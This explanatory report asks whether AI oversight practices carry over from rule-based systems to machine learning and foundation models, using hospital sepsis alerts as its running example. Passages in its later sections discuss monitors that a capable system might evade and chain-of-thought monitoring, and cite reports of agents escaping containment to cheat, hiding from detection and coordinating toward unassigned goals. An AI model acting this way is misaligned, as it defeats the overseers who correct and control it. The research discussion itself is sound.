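# Which AI oversight practices carry over from one kind of AI to the next, and which depend on how the system is built

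## Three ways of building AI and four ways of overseeing it

AI oversight is how people detect, limit, correct or stop what an AI system does. People have reviewed, restricted, watched and switched off AI systems since the first expert systems of the 1970s. Since then, engineers have twice changed how they build AI, and hospitals, companies and regulators have applied habits from the older systems to the newer ones. Laws tend to be written as if this works. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, whatever their design.

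This report compares three paradigms, or broad ways of building AI. In a rule-based system, people write the rules that the computer follows. Expert systems are rule-based systems that encode a specialist's knowledge. One example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections and could list the rules behind its advice. In classical machine learning, engineers fit a model to data for a single task, such as detecting pedestrians. A foundation model is trained on very broad data and can do many tasks. Large language models are foundation models, and developers also use them to build agents, which take a series of actions using tools, with little or no human input between steps.

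An architecture is the layout of a system's computation. The transformer, for example, is the architecture behind most language models. The term is narrower than "paradigm" because a single paradigm can contain several architectures.

### One hospital warning, built three ways

Sepsis, the body's runaway response to infection, kills an estimated 11 million people a year. Early treatment helps, so hospitals want software that warns of sepsis, and they have now built such software with each of the three paradigms.

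*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule-based version, an alert at five Saudi hospitals that gives a patient one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, 22 or more breaths a minute, and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours trigger the alert. Its behaviour comes entirely from those thresholds, which the hospitals took from a published score called qSOFA. The hospitals' own software staff can change it by editing a number, and a doctor who doubts an alert can recalculate the score at the bedside. The alert also seems to save lives. *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (Patient Safety Learning, 2024) reports that a randomised trial found significantly fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days. NEJM Journal Watch gives the trial's size as 45 wards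 and 60,000 adults.

A system with readable rules can still be unclear in other ways. At Penn State's medical center in Hershey, a similar alert appears whenever a clinician opens the chart of a patient who meets the criteria. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that the alert offers several replies, none of which shows whether choosing it will silence the alert.

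Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, built its warning from data instead. The first Epic Sepsis Model, from 2018, was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a risk score. The weights were not written by hand but set by a fitting procedure to match past patient records, and the inputs included doctors' antibiotic orders. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when evaluators used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. It "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology." Someone might have guessed the problem from the list of inputs, but only tests on patient data could show its size.

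In 2022 Epic replaced the formula with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new model through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Epic controls the proprietary design, and each health system fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. A reviewer there mostly sees numbers: a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and, if they compile one, a track record. The same score can also mean different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37, so a score of 20 would trigger an alert only at Michigan.

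Moving from regression to trees changed the architecture but not the paradigm. COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, also has a different architecture but belongs to the same paradigm. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) tested it in two San Diego emergency departments. After the launch, the sepsis death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than projected. The study had no simultaneous control group, and the drop was significant at only one of the two hospitals, so the evidence for COMPOSER is weaker than the Saudi trial's evidence for three thresholds.

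The San Diego group then added a foundation model. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting system, COMPOSER-LLM. The neural network still scores every patient each hour, and a score above 0.75 triggers an alert. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, searches the doctors' notes for signs such as fever. For each sign, a prompt in plain English instructs the model to answer yes or no on whether it is present, with a short justification. The software runs each prompt three times and takes the majority answer. A calculator then uses the signs to rank sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it. An alert goes out if sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

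The group ran the system live with its alerts hidden from staff. About 58% of its alarms were correct, compared with 25% for the neural network alone, and both caught 71% of cases. The scoring was generous, however, so the real gain may well be smaller. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, while an alert for a patient without it counted as false only if sepsis ranked first.

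This system's behaviour comes from the text Mixtral's developer trained it on, the hospital's prompt, a list of signs two physicians helped draw up, and probabilities fitted to past patients. Hospital staff can rewrite the prompt in a minute, and a reviewer can read the prompt and the justifications.

A rule in a prompt does not bind a language model the way a threshold binds a rule engine, even though people can read both. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, gave several open models the written rules for scoring severe illness, along with a worked example. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters derived the points for a patient's age correctly 20% of the time. A model about a ninth of that size was correct every time after the researchers fine-tuned it on worked cases. An automatic parser marked the answers, so some of the misses may be formatting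 errors, and data-privacy rules kept the larger commercial models out of the comparison. Staniek and colleagues warn that a correct written derivation doesn't prove that the model computed its answer that way.

Some developers have moved from systems that give warnings to systems that recommend treatment. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) introduces SepsisAgent, which proposes fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, simulates how the patient would respond, and revises the plan before recommending it. The developers tested SepsisAgent on stored patient records. An overseer of such a system would have to catch wrong prescriptions as well as missed cases.

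### Review, limits, monitoring and shutdown

Human review means that a person judges a system's output before anyone acts on it. When COMPOSER flags a patient, a nurse sees the alert with the model's top reasons and picks one of three responses: no infection suspected, treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. Nurses in San Diego chose to notify the doctor more than half the time and left about 6% of alerts unanswered. It is harder to know how well they judged, because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

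Capability limits restrict in advance what a system can do or which cases it can handle. COMPOSER has one built in. It compares each patient with those in its training data and returns "indeterminate" if the match is too poor.

Monitoring means continuing to watch a system for signs of trouble. The San Diego hospitals use a dashboard to compare the median of every input with limits from the training data, so that they can detect changes in the patients or the measurements. Every two weeks, staff also check how many cases the model catches and how many of its alarms are right. The hospitals have a standing plan to retrain the model if these figures fall too low.

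Shutdown means stopping the system, for a while or for good. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later found that the share of patients setting off alerts had risen from 9% to 21% across the hospitals they studied. They did not check whether the extra alerts were wrong, and many may have been right, because the patients still in hospital were sicker. The nurses would have had trouble keeping up either way.

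### Oversight, control and effectiveness

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), a critical review of how people use the terms "control" and "oversight", separates two things that regulators often conflate. Control takes place before or during a system's operation, to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs the damage and gives people reasons to prevent the next one. The paper calls the two together "supervision", though most laws and researchers use "oversight" for both.

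Under this scheme, COMPOSER's "indeterminate" verdict and the Michigan pause are control, while the fortnightly accuracy check is oversight. The nurse could count as either. Manheim and Homewood discuss a factory line with a quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe the inspector as overseeing the line, or treat the line and inspector as one system with a control inside it. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, provided that managers state plainly how the supervision works.

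The distinction is useful because control and oversight have different requirements. Control requires either limits that someone has defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time. Oversight requires that someone be able to detect failures, which takes an understanding of the system. The details of what overseers must understand "will differ greatly depending on system architecture," but the review leaves them largely unexplored.

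*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a definition of effective human oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Under this definition, human oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. In the least demanding form, a person takes over when the system fails. A more demanding form requires the person to spot and override individual errors, and the most demanding requires person and machine together to do better than either would alone.

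This definition applies however the system was built, but some of the preconditions for meeting it depend on the design. Overseers can monitor only if the relevant information reaches them, they notice it and they read it correctly. They can intervene only if they have the authority and skill to act and some workable action exists. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list from earlier research: knowledge of the system, power to change what it does, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control and intentions depend on the overseer, who can be tired or unmotivated whatever the system. Knowledge and power also depend on the system, so they are the conditions most likely to fail when the paradigm changes.

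### The claim under test

The claim is that an oversight principle that reduces harm in one kind of AI system will reduce harm in every other kind, however the system is built. This covers changes of architecture and changes of paradigm, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. When the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026 replaced Epic's regression model with its tree-based one, they changed nothing in the clinical workflow except which model triggered the alerts. So an oversight routine can stay in place through a change of architecture, although nobody measured whether clinicians caught the new model's mistakes as well as the old one's. This is little help in predicting the effects of a change of paradigm, such as a hospital's move from three thresholds to a language model.

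A practice is one particular way of carrying out a principle. For example, the setting that silences Epic's alerts at one hospital is a way of carrying out the principle that a person can stop the system. Principles this general are hard to refute, because if a stop mechanism fails on a new kind of system, a defender can reply that the principle still holds and the engineers need a better mechanism. The evidence therefore has to come from practices.

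A practice transfers if it reduces harm in a new paradigm *for the same reason* as in the old one. Suppose answering alerts saves lives on the Saudi wards because the physician goes and examines the patient. That reason still applies when a neural network produces the alert. But if it works because the physician can redo the sum and spot a mistyped blood pressure, the reason no longer applies to COMPOSER. A nurse answering a COMPOSER alert appears to be doing the same job but cannot redo the calculation. A trial that compares wards with and without the alert cannot show which explanation is correct.

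Most of the documented harms from rule-based systems come from plain automation in hospitals, benefit offices and air defence. Few come from expert systems in the strict sense, and MYCIN itself never went into routine clinical use. A critic could object that the automation cases are not about AI at all, and European regulators would partly agree. *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, from the law firm CMS, explains that the EU's definition covers systems that learn from data and systems that draw inferences from knowledge encoded by experts. *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), from the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists early medical expert systems as AI but excludes software that only executes rules written by people. On that reading MYCIN counts and the Saudi sepsis alert probably doesn't, although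 the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding and warn against applying the definition mechanically. The objection matters less for oversight than it would in court, because a nurse facing a wrong alert has the same problem whether or not the software legally counts as AI.

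## The case that oversight principles hold for any system

People who think oversight principles hold for any system base their case on the limits of the person doing the overseeing. A nurse who gets a wrong alert has limited time, limited information and only the skills she has kept in practice, whatever kind of system produced the alert. They can cite two papers written long before today's AI.

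### Speed and attention

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine can escape human control just by being faster than people, even if it isn't cleverer. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Likewise, people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, and then "our effective control of our machines may be nullified."

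People who can stop a machine also need to know when to stop it. Wiener compared people without this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they cannot feel their body's position. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that if nobody can intervene in time, people had better make certain beforehand that the goal they give the machine is "the purpose which we really desire."

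The machines in the bottle factory don't need to learn, but Wiener applied the same reasoning to machines that do, such as the checkers programs of his day, which could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. He only partly supports the view that old principles carry over, since he warned against bringing to new machines "the assumptions which seemed axiomatic a generation ago." But the assumption he had in mind was that people can always interfere with a machine they have made, and the precautions he recommended apply whether or not the machine learns.

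Designers of factories and aircraft automate what they can and leave the rest to human operators, who usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that people are badly placed to do either. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, and in an emergency they have no time to work out what state the process is in. Operators who ran plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process.

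Checking the computer's decisions is no easier. A computer that applies fully specified criteria is faster than its operators and takes more factors into account, so they cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operators' judgment should override the computer's. Bainbridge wrote that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task," and the crews whose Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 faced a similar one.

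Bainbridge recommends using alarms to monitor the plant, with further alarms in case those fail. Shutdown should be automatic if it is simple and cheap. If a failure can unfold within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot achieve that and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at handling failures.

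The half-hour limit is a fact about people, so it should apply equally to someone supervising a neural network. One of Bainbridge's remedies is harder to carry over. When a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and work at a speed that the person could follow, even if this made it less efficient. Engineers can build a rule-based system that way, but they may not know how to do it for a neural network.

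### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a general theory of accidents that covers software, operators, managers and regulators together. Her collaborator Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, states its central idea as "Accidents are caused by inadequate control." Accidents can happen when parts break, but also when every part works as specified and the combination is unsafe.

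*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no part failed. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. When the legs unfolded, the sensors gave false signals, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The engineers knew about these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

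Leveson describes such a system as a control loop. A *controller*, here the landing software, sends *control actions*, such as "shut down the engines", to a *controlled process*, here the descent. *Feedback* from the leg sensors updates the controller's *process model*, its internal picture of the state of the process, which it uses to choose its next action. Over Mars, the process model showed that the spacecraft had landed while it was still falling. If the controller is a person, the process model is whatever that person believes about the process. Loops can also be stacked. When a pilot supervises an autopilot that controls the wings, the autopilot is both a controller and part of a controlled process.

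Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to label the parts of a control loop by what they do rather than how they are built, so a part is called "autobrake controller" instead of "single board computer". An arrow in the diagram means that one part can send another a command, not that the other will obey. The diagram can therefore be used for a language model, which may not follow its instructions.

Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draw the control loops, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen. In the third step, they consider four ways an action can be unsafe. An aircraft's automatic brakes, for instance, might not come on at landing, might come on during takeoff, might come on too late after touchdown, or might release before the plane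 has slowed down.

The same four categories fit very different kinds of software. Suppose a hospital lets a computer order intravenous fluids for patients with suspected sepsis. In one version, a rule engine places the order when a patient scores two points. In the other, a language-model agent reads the patient's records and places the order. The failures below are hypothetical.

| How the order is unsafe | Rule engine | Language-model agent |
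|---|---|---|
| The patient needs fluids and no order goes out | Nobody has entered the blood pressure, so the score stays at one | The agent misses a low reading in a long set of notes |
| An order goes out and the fluids do harm | The patient has heart failure, which the rules leave out | The agent mixes up two patients' records |
| The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The engine updates its scores only every few hours | The agent orders fluids before looking up the patient's heart history |
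| The infusion stops too soon or runs too long | No rule ends it when blood pressure recovers | The agent's session ends and nothing else stops the infusion |

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete" because a necessary action can be missing, or an action that happens can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. Every failure therefore fits one of the categories, but an analyst may still miss some failures.

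Both columns lead to the same safety constraints. For example, the infusion must stop once blood pressure recovers. But the causes and repairs differ. An engineer can fix the rule engine by adding a rule about heart failure. Adding the same rule to the agent's prompt may not work, since language models apply written rules unreliably. The unsafe actions look the same whatever the software, but the analyst has to know how the software works to explain and prevent them.

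### From aircraft to AI

Assurance is the work of showing that a system is safe enough to use. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who first wrote about assurance for AI more than 35 years ago, break the process used for aircraft into eight steps in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do there, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements deal with all the hazards. Then they specify how the system will work, and build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements. Finally they write an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe.

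According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the implementation. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, as is typical, the mistake came earlier, when the engineers did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. This is good evidence that oversight principles carry over, because the steps that have failed in practice are mainly about the aircraft and its surroundings, and they would be just as necessary if a neural network were flying the plane.

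Nearly all of these steps are harder with AI. Engineers don't understand machine-learning models well enough to specify them in detail or verify them. With foundation models, the developer also doesn't know where customers will use the model, so it can't do the first five steps properly and has to leave them to whoever builds the application. That leaves testing from the outside, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests "deliver very low confidence". Their companion report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), also says that testing alone is insufficient.

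Developers have no guarantee that the training data covers the conditions the system will meet, which makes the tests weaker still. Dietterich (2025), in slides on machine learning for safety engineering, points out that learning theory offers only statistical guarantees, and only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Developers often train on data collected for another purpose.

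Bloomfield and Rushby propose an old method from critical systems, which is to put a guard around the part that nobody can verify. A guard is a simple, well-verified program that checks what the complicated part does while it runs. Nuclear engineers similarly protect a reactor using a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without modelling everything that happens in the core. Guards are useful when checking a result is easier than producing it. In the hospital example, a guard could easily block any order above a set volume of fluid, but checking whether the patient should have fluids at all is about as hard as the original decision.

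Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes having a person approve every decision as an extreme form of oversight. They say the reviewer usually ends up approving decisions without scrutiny, or the company loses out to a less careful competitor.

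Narayanan and Kapoor would rather draw on methods that engineers already use for other software. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. A circuit breaker halts a system when it crosses a set threshold, like the trading curbs introduced after the stock market's 2010 "flash crash". Least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives each program access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor consider control techniques from fields like these "equally applicable to AI". They also answer Wiener's worry about speed. Where a task is too fast for people, as in reactor control, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

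Least privilege is perhaps the best example for the view that oversight principles hold for any system. A program without access to the payroll database can't alter it directly, whether it uses rules or a neural network, and nobody has to understand how the program works to know this.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the Epic sepsis model supports their case less well. They cite it to show that errors are hard to catch in complex models with many inputs, and they concede that auditing methods still need to improve. But the model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of trained model. It relied on doctors' antibiotic orders, an error that can't occur with hand-written blood pressure thresholds. So auditors have to check even a simple trained model for a kind of error that they don't have to look for in hand-written rules.

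The essay explicitly leaves out military AI and assumes that AI systems won't be much more capable than people working with AI. Readers who reject that assumption have less reason to trust a circuit breaker, because a more capable system might find a way around it.

### The argument and the charge of emptiness

None of these authors gives the whole argument in one place. Put together from their work, it goes roughly like this:

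1. A system causes harm through what it does, or fails to do, to the world around it.
2. To prevent the harm, someone or something must have a way to act, good enough feedback, a good enough picture of the process, and time to use them.
3. People's speed, attention and skill are limited in the same ways whatever they are overseeing.
4. None of this depends on how the system computes its outputs.
5. Therefore, oversight principles based on these needs and limits hold for rule-based systems, classical machine learning and foundation models alike.

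The weak point is the claim that nothing here depends on how the system computes its outputs. The needs themselves don't, but whether a given arrangement meets them often does. Redoing the sum, for example, works for the Saudi sepsis alert but not for COMPOSER. The argument shows that overseers of every system need feedback they can use, but not that a practice that provides it on one system will do so on the next.

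Another objection is that these principles are too general to act on. "Give the overseer adequate feedback" is good advice for both a nuclear plant and a bakery, but a hospital that has to arrange human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act would still not know which staff should monitor which screens.

Some oversight principles are definite. Bainbridge's half-hour limit, for example, rules out the common practice of having one person watch a reliable system for a whole shift. Vaguer principles can still produce specific findings when analysts apply them to a particular system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent in a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One of the methods alone turned up about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For instance, the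 documents name someone who can expand the agent's deployment, but nobody with the authority to reduce it or to pause or restrict the agent.

Carlucci and colleagues also question a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, given how fast an agent can act. This is Wiener's argument applied to a specific delay. Half an hour might be fine for software that updates a report once a night, but far too long for an agent that can change a company's code. The same principle leads to opposite conclusions about the two systems, so it is not empty.

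Other groups have turned the analysis into rules that software can enforce. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kapravelos and Xu (2026) use STPA to find hazards in an agent's work, such as leaking sensitive data. They then write limits on where data may flow and in what order the agent may use its tools. To make the limits enforceable, they propose labelling every tool with its capabilities, confidentiality and level of trust. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses a language model for safety analysis. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. The developers derived 29 principles from the analysis and tied each to a specific point in the code.

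This fairly answers the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't show that the principles reduce harm. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so some of the missing people may exist inside real companies. They also acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw different loops and find different hazards. Much of the findings' usefulness comes from the analysts' knowledge of coding agents, which the general method doesn't supply.

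Safety engineers do not think all their methods carry over either. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that many older techniques, which trace accidents to broken parts, are insufficient for AI. Those techniques worked best on systems that were mostly deterministic and did not learn. Barrett and colleagues chose Leveson's approach because it also covers accidents in which every part behaves as intended. They leave open whether it would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, and say there can be no evidence on this yet.

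## The case that each way of building AI needs its own oversight

People who think each way of building AI needs its own oversight base their argument on the machine rather than the overseer. Engineers design a safety method for a particular kind of system, and if they stop building that kind, the method may have nothing to apply to.

### Planning car safety in the age of horses

A computer scientist left a 2018 workshop on AI safety with a doubt about the research. Much of it tests safety methods on present systems in the hope that they will also work on far more powerful ones. The doubt, known as the "paradigmatic gap", is that AI might change so much in the meantime that neither the problems nor the solutions still matter.

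In this argument, AI researchers are like city planners in the 1890s, when New York had over a hundred thousand working horses. Their manure and carcasses filled the streets, and flies helped to spread typhoid. A sensible planner would have worked on removing the waste. Then cars replaced the horses, the waste disappeared, and cities had to deal with exhaust fumes and drunk drivers. Collisions were a danger in both periods, but cars needed safety measures, such as airbags, that were very different from those used against runaway horses.

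The computer scientist listed features of machine learning that a new paradigm might drop. He expected most of them to be obsolete within decades and concluded that a safety method should work with or without them. Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, then AI safety researchers at DeepMind, prepared a conference session in which they scored each feature from 1 to 10 on how much safety research relies on it and on how likely general AI is to have it.

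| Assumption | What Krakovna and Leike thought |
|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards | Useful for early versions of safety methods, and not hard to do without later |
| The system learns by acting and receiving rewards (reinforcement learning) | Safety research relies on it heavily, and they would be very surprised if general AI worked differently |
| The world moves between well-defined states, and its patterns stay the same over time | Useful for early versions, and not hard to do without later |
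| The system picks from a set of separate actions | Safety research relies on it heavily, but it may not hold |
| The designer fixes in advance what each action does | They weren't sure what this meant, and took it to mean that the system can't invent new actions |
| The system learns by small adjustments to a fixed set of numbers | Much safety research doesn't depend on it |
| The system works on separate tasks or objectives | They disagreed, probably because they read it differently |
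| Learning is a matter of estimating probabilities | They weren't sure what the alternative would be |

So only one assumption was both important to safety research and doubtful, and Krakovna expected researchers to find a way around it. An audience member suggested another assumption, that a system is separate from its surroundings, which would be false for an agent that can alter the computer it runs on. Krakovna thought safety research relies heavily on this assumption and that it is only moderately likely to hold. The scores were quick intuitive judgments by two people rating the prospects of their own field.

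They also answered the comparison with horses, arguing that someone in the 1890s could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts for carriages, all of which would have been useful in cars. Leike suggested that planners could have imagined super-fast horses, which would have led them to the idea of highways without pedestrians. The planners would also have worried about some things that turned out to be harmless, such as the effect of high speed on the human body, but Krakovna thought planning ahead was worth some needless worry.

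The answer works for some dangers. A seat belt protects a passenger who keeps moving when the vehicle stops, whether a horse or an engine pulls it, but manure removal was needed only because of horses. This difference is much easier to see now than it was in 1890. The comparison therefore can't settle whether AI oversight carries over in general, and someone has to ask of each practice whether the danger it addresses depends on how the system is built.

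The rise of foundation models since 2018 is a partial test of the list. Developers still train these models by small adjustments to a fixed set of numbers, mostly before deployment. Even the assumption that Krakovna and Leike doubted has held for language models, which pick each word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The assumption of separate tasks has most clearly failed, and this has mattered a great deal for oversight because a model without a set task is much harder to test. So an important oversight practice can fail even when most of the items on the list still hold. But eight years is too short to refute a prediction about decades.

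### Evidence from systems that may lack the danger

Some alignment researchers make the stronger claim that current AI provides almost no data about how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The systems they fear can plan internally, predict how people will react, and deceive people, and humans are the only known examples of anything like this. On this view, language models respond to text without plotting anything, which makes them safe but also limits what they can do.

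Developers are trying to remove that limit. If they succeed, they will also remove the safety it provides, perhaps through a change so small that they still think of the new system as just another language model. They would then be relying on reassuring results from a different kind of system.

The argument depends on the premise that general ability and hidden plotting occur together. The main evidence for this is that humans have both. If a system has to be capable of hidden plotting to count as AGI, the argument partly assumes its conclusion, because defenders can reject any well-behaved AI as a counterexample by saying it wasn't the right kind.

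One critic of the premise pointed out that people also tend to care about others and not to destroy the world, so generalising from humans could just as well be reassuring. Another gave around a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development while still unable to do any serious planning outside the text it writes. Overseers could then look for dangerous plans by reading that text, which is the hope behind chain-of-thought monitoring.

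In reply, the person who made the argument admitted that wanting a catchy claim might have influenced the wording, but mostly stood by it. They restated the core point as the claim that the limits of current models' thinking don't necessarily apply to AGI. That version is much easier to defend. If a monitor has only watched systems that don't try to evade it, its record is weak evidence about whether it would catch one that does.

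Recent events have weakened the claim that current systems are harmless in this way. Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. If today's agents do these things, researchers can learn something about dangerous AI by studying them. A defender might reply that an agent with tools and extra training is no longer a plain language model, and that this is exactly the kind of change the argument was meant to warn about. Both sides should be able to agree that a team that judges a system safe should write down which features that judgment depends on, and judge again when one of them changes.

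### Nothing written to compare with

To show that software is wrong, an engineer needs something to compare it with. If the Saudi sepsis alert gave its blood-pressure point at 110 instead of 100, it would break the rule, and anyone could check that. If doctors decide that 100 is the wrong threshold, the mistake is in the rule, and they can discuss it without looking at the software.

A trained model gives engineers less to check. Epic's first sepsis model had no rules about how to recognise sepsis, so it broke none when it came to rely on doctors' antibiotic orders. OpenAI has acknowledged the same problem with its own models, as quoted in Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviours that emerge." The problem also makes it hard to apply aviation software standards, under which engineers trace code back to written requirements.

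This argument from specification is correct about the inside of the model but not about its results. A hospital can still require that an alert come before doctors suspect sepsis, and Epic's model did badly when evaluators in effect tested it against that requirement. But the hospital has no readable account of how the model will meet the requirement with patients it hasn't been tested on. A reviewer can work out what a rule with three thresholds will do for every possible patient, but can only test a trained model on a sample.

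Hand-written rules don't always capture what people intended either. The Mars Polar Lander's software requirements left out a danger that its engineers knew about. With foundation models, people again write down some of their intentions, this time as prompts. A reviewer can compare a model's output with its prompt, even though the model may not follow the prompt.

One response is to train a model to learn the specification as well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) points out that machine learning is good at fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Some of what users want may have no simple formal definition, so a system may have to learn it from examples. This could well describe what people want better than any list of rules. But the learned specification is then another trained model, and the overseer has no written statement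 of intent to check it against.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that the architecture of optimisation-based systems prevents them from being governed by norms. It compares them to a recording of courtroom testimony, which may contain the same words as a witness's statement but isn't bound by the duty to tell the truth. Whether or not this is right about agency, an overseer mainly needs to know when the difference will affect a system's behaviour. According to the paper, this happens in new situations, under deliberate attack and when objectives conflict, and people can test any kind of system under those conditions.

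### Scientist AI

If some designs are much easier to oversee than others, developers could choose them for that reason. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build one such design, which he calls Scientist AI.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05.

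The Predictor's training data separates facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a company that says its product is safe. The data records as a fact that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the product is safe. This is meant to stop the Predictor from learning to imitate what people say, including when they are lying or protecting themselves.

Developers also train the Predictor without regard to how its predictions affect the world. LawZero illustrates why with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make it come true. A Predictor rewarded according to how events turned out after it made its predictions might also learn to make them come true. Developers therefore score it only on a fixed set of past data.

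Before the system releases an answer, it estimates how likely the answer is to cause a harm its designers listed, and compares this with the risk of saying nothing. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor may give the steps a 55% chance of working, but if releasing this number has a 30% chance of causing the listed harm, the system withholds it.

The formal guarantee is about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the listed harm above a set limit even with these checks in place:

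*probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

All possible Predictors can be sorted into groups by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training has favoured some over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

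The inequality is useful only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a Predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way, over many questions, to cause serious harm. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards this. These arguments are plausible, but they aren't measurements of a real model.

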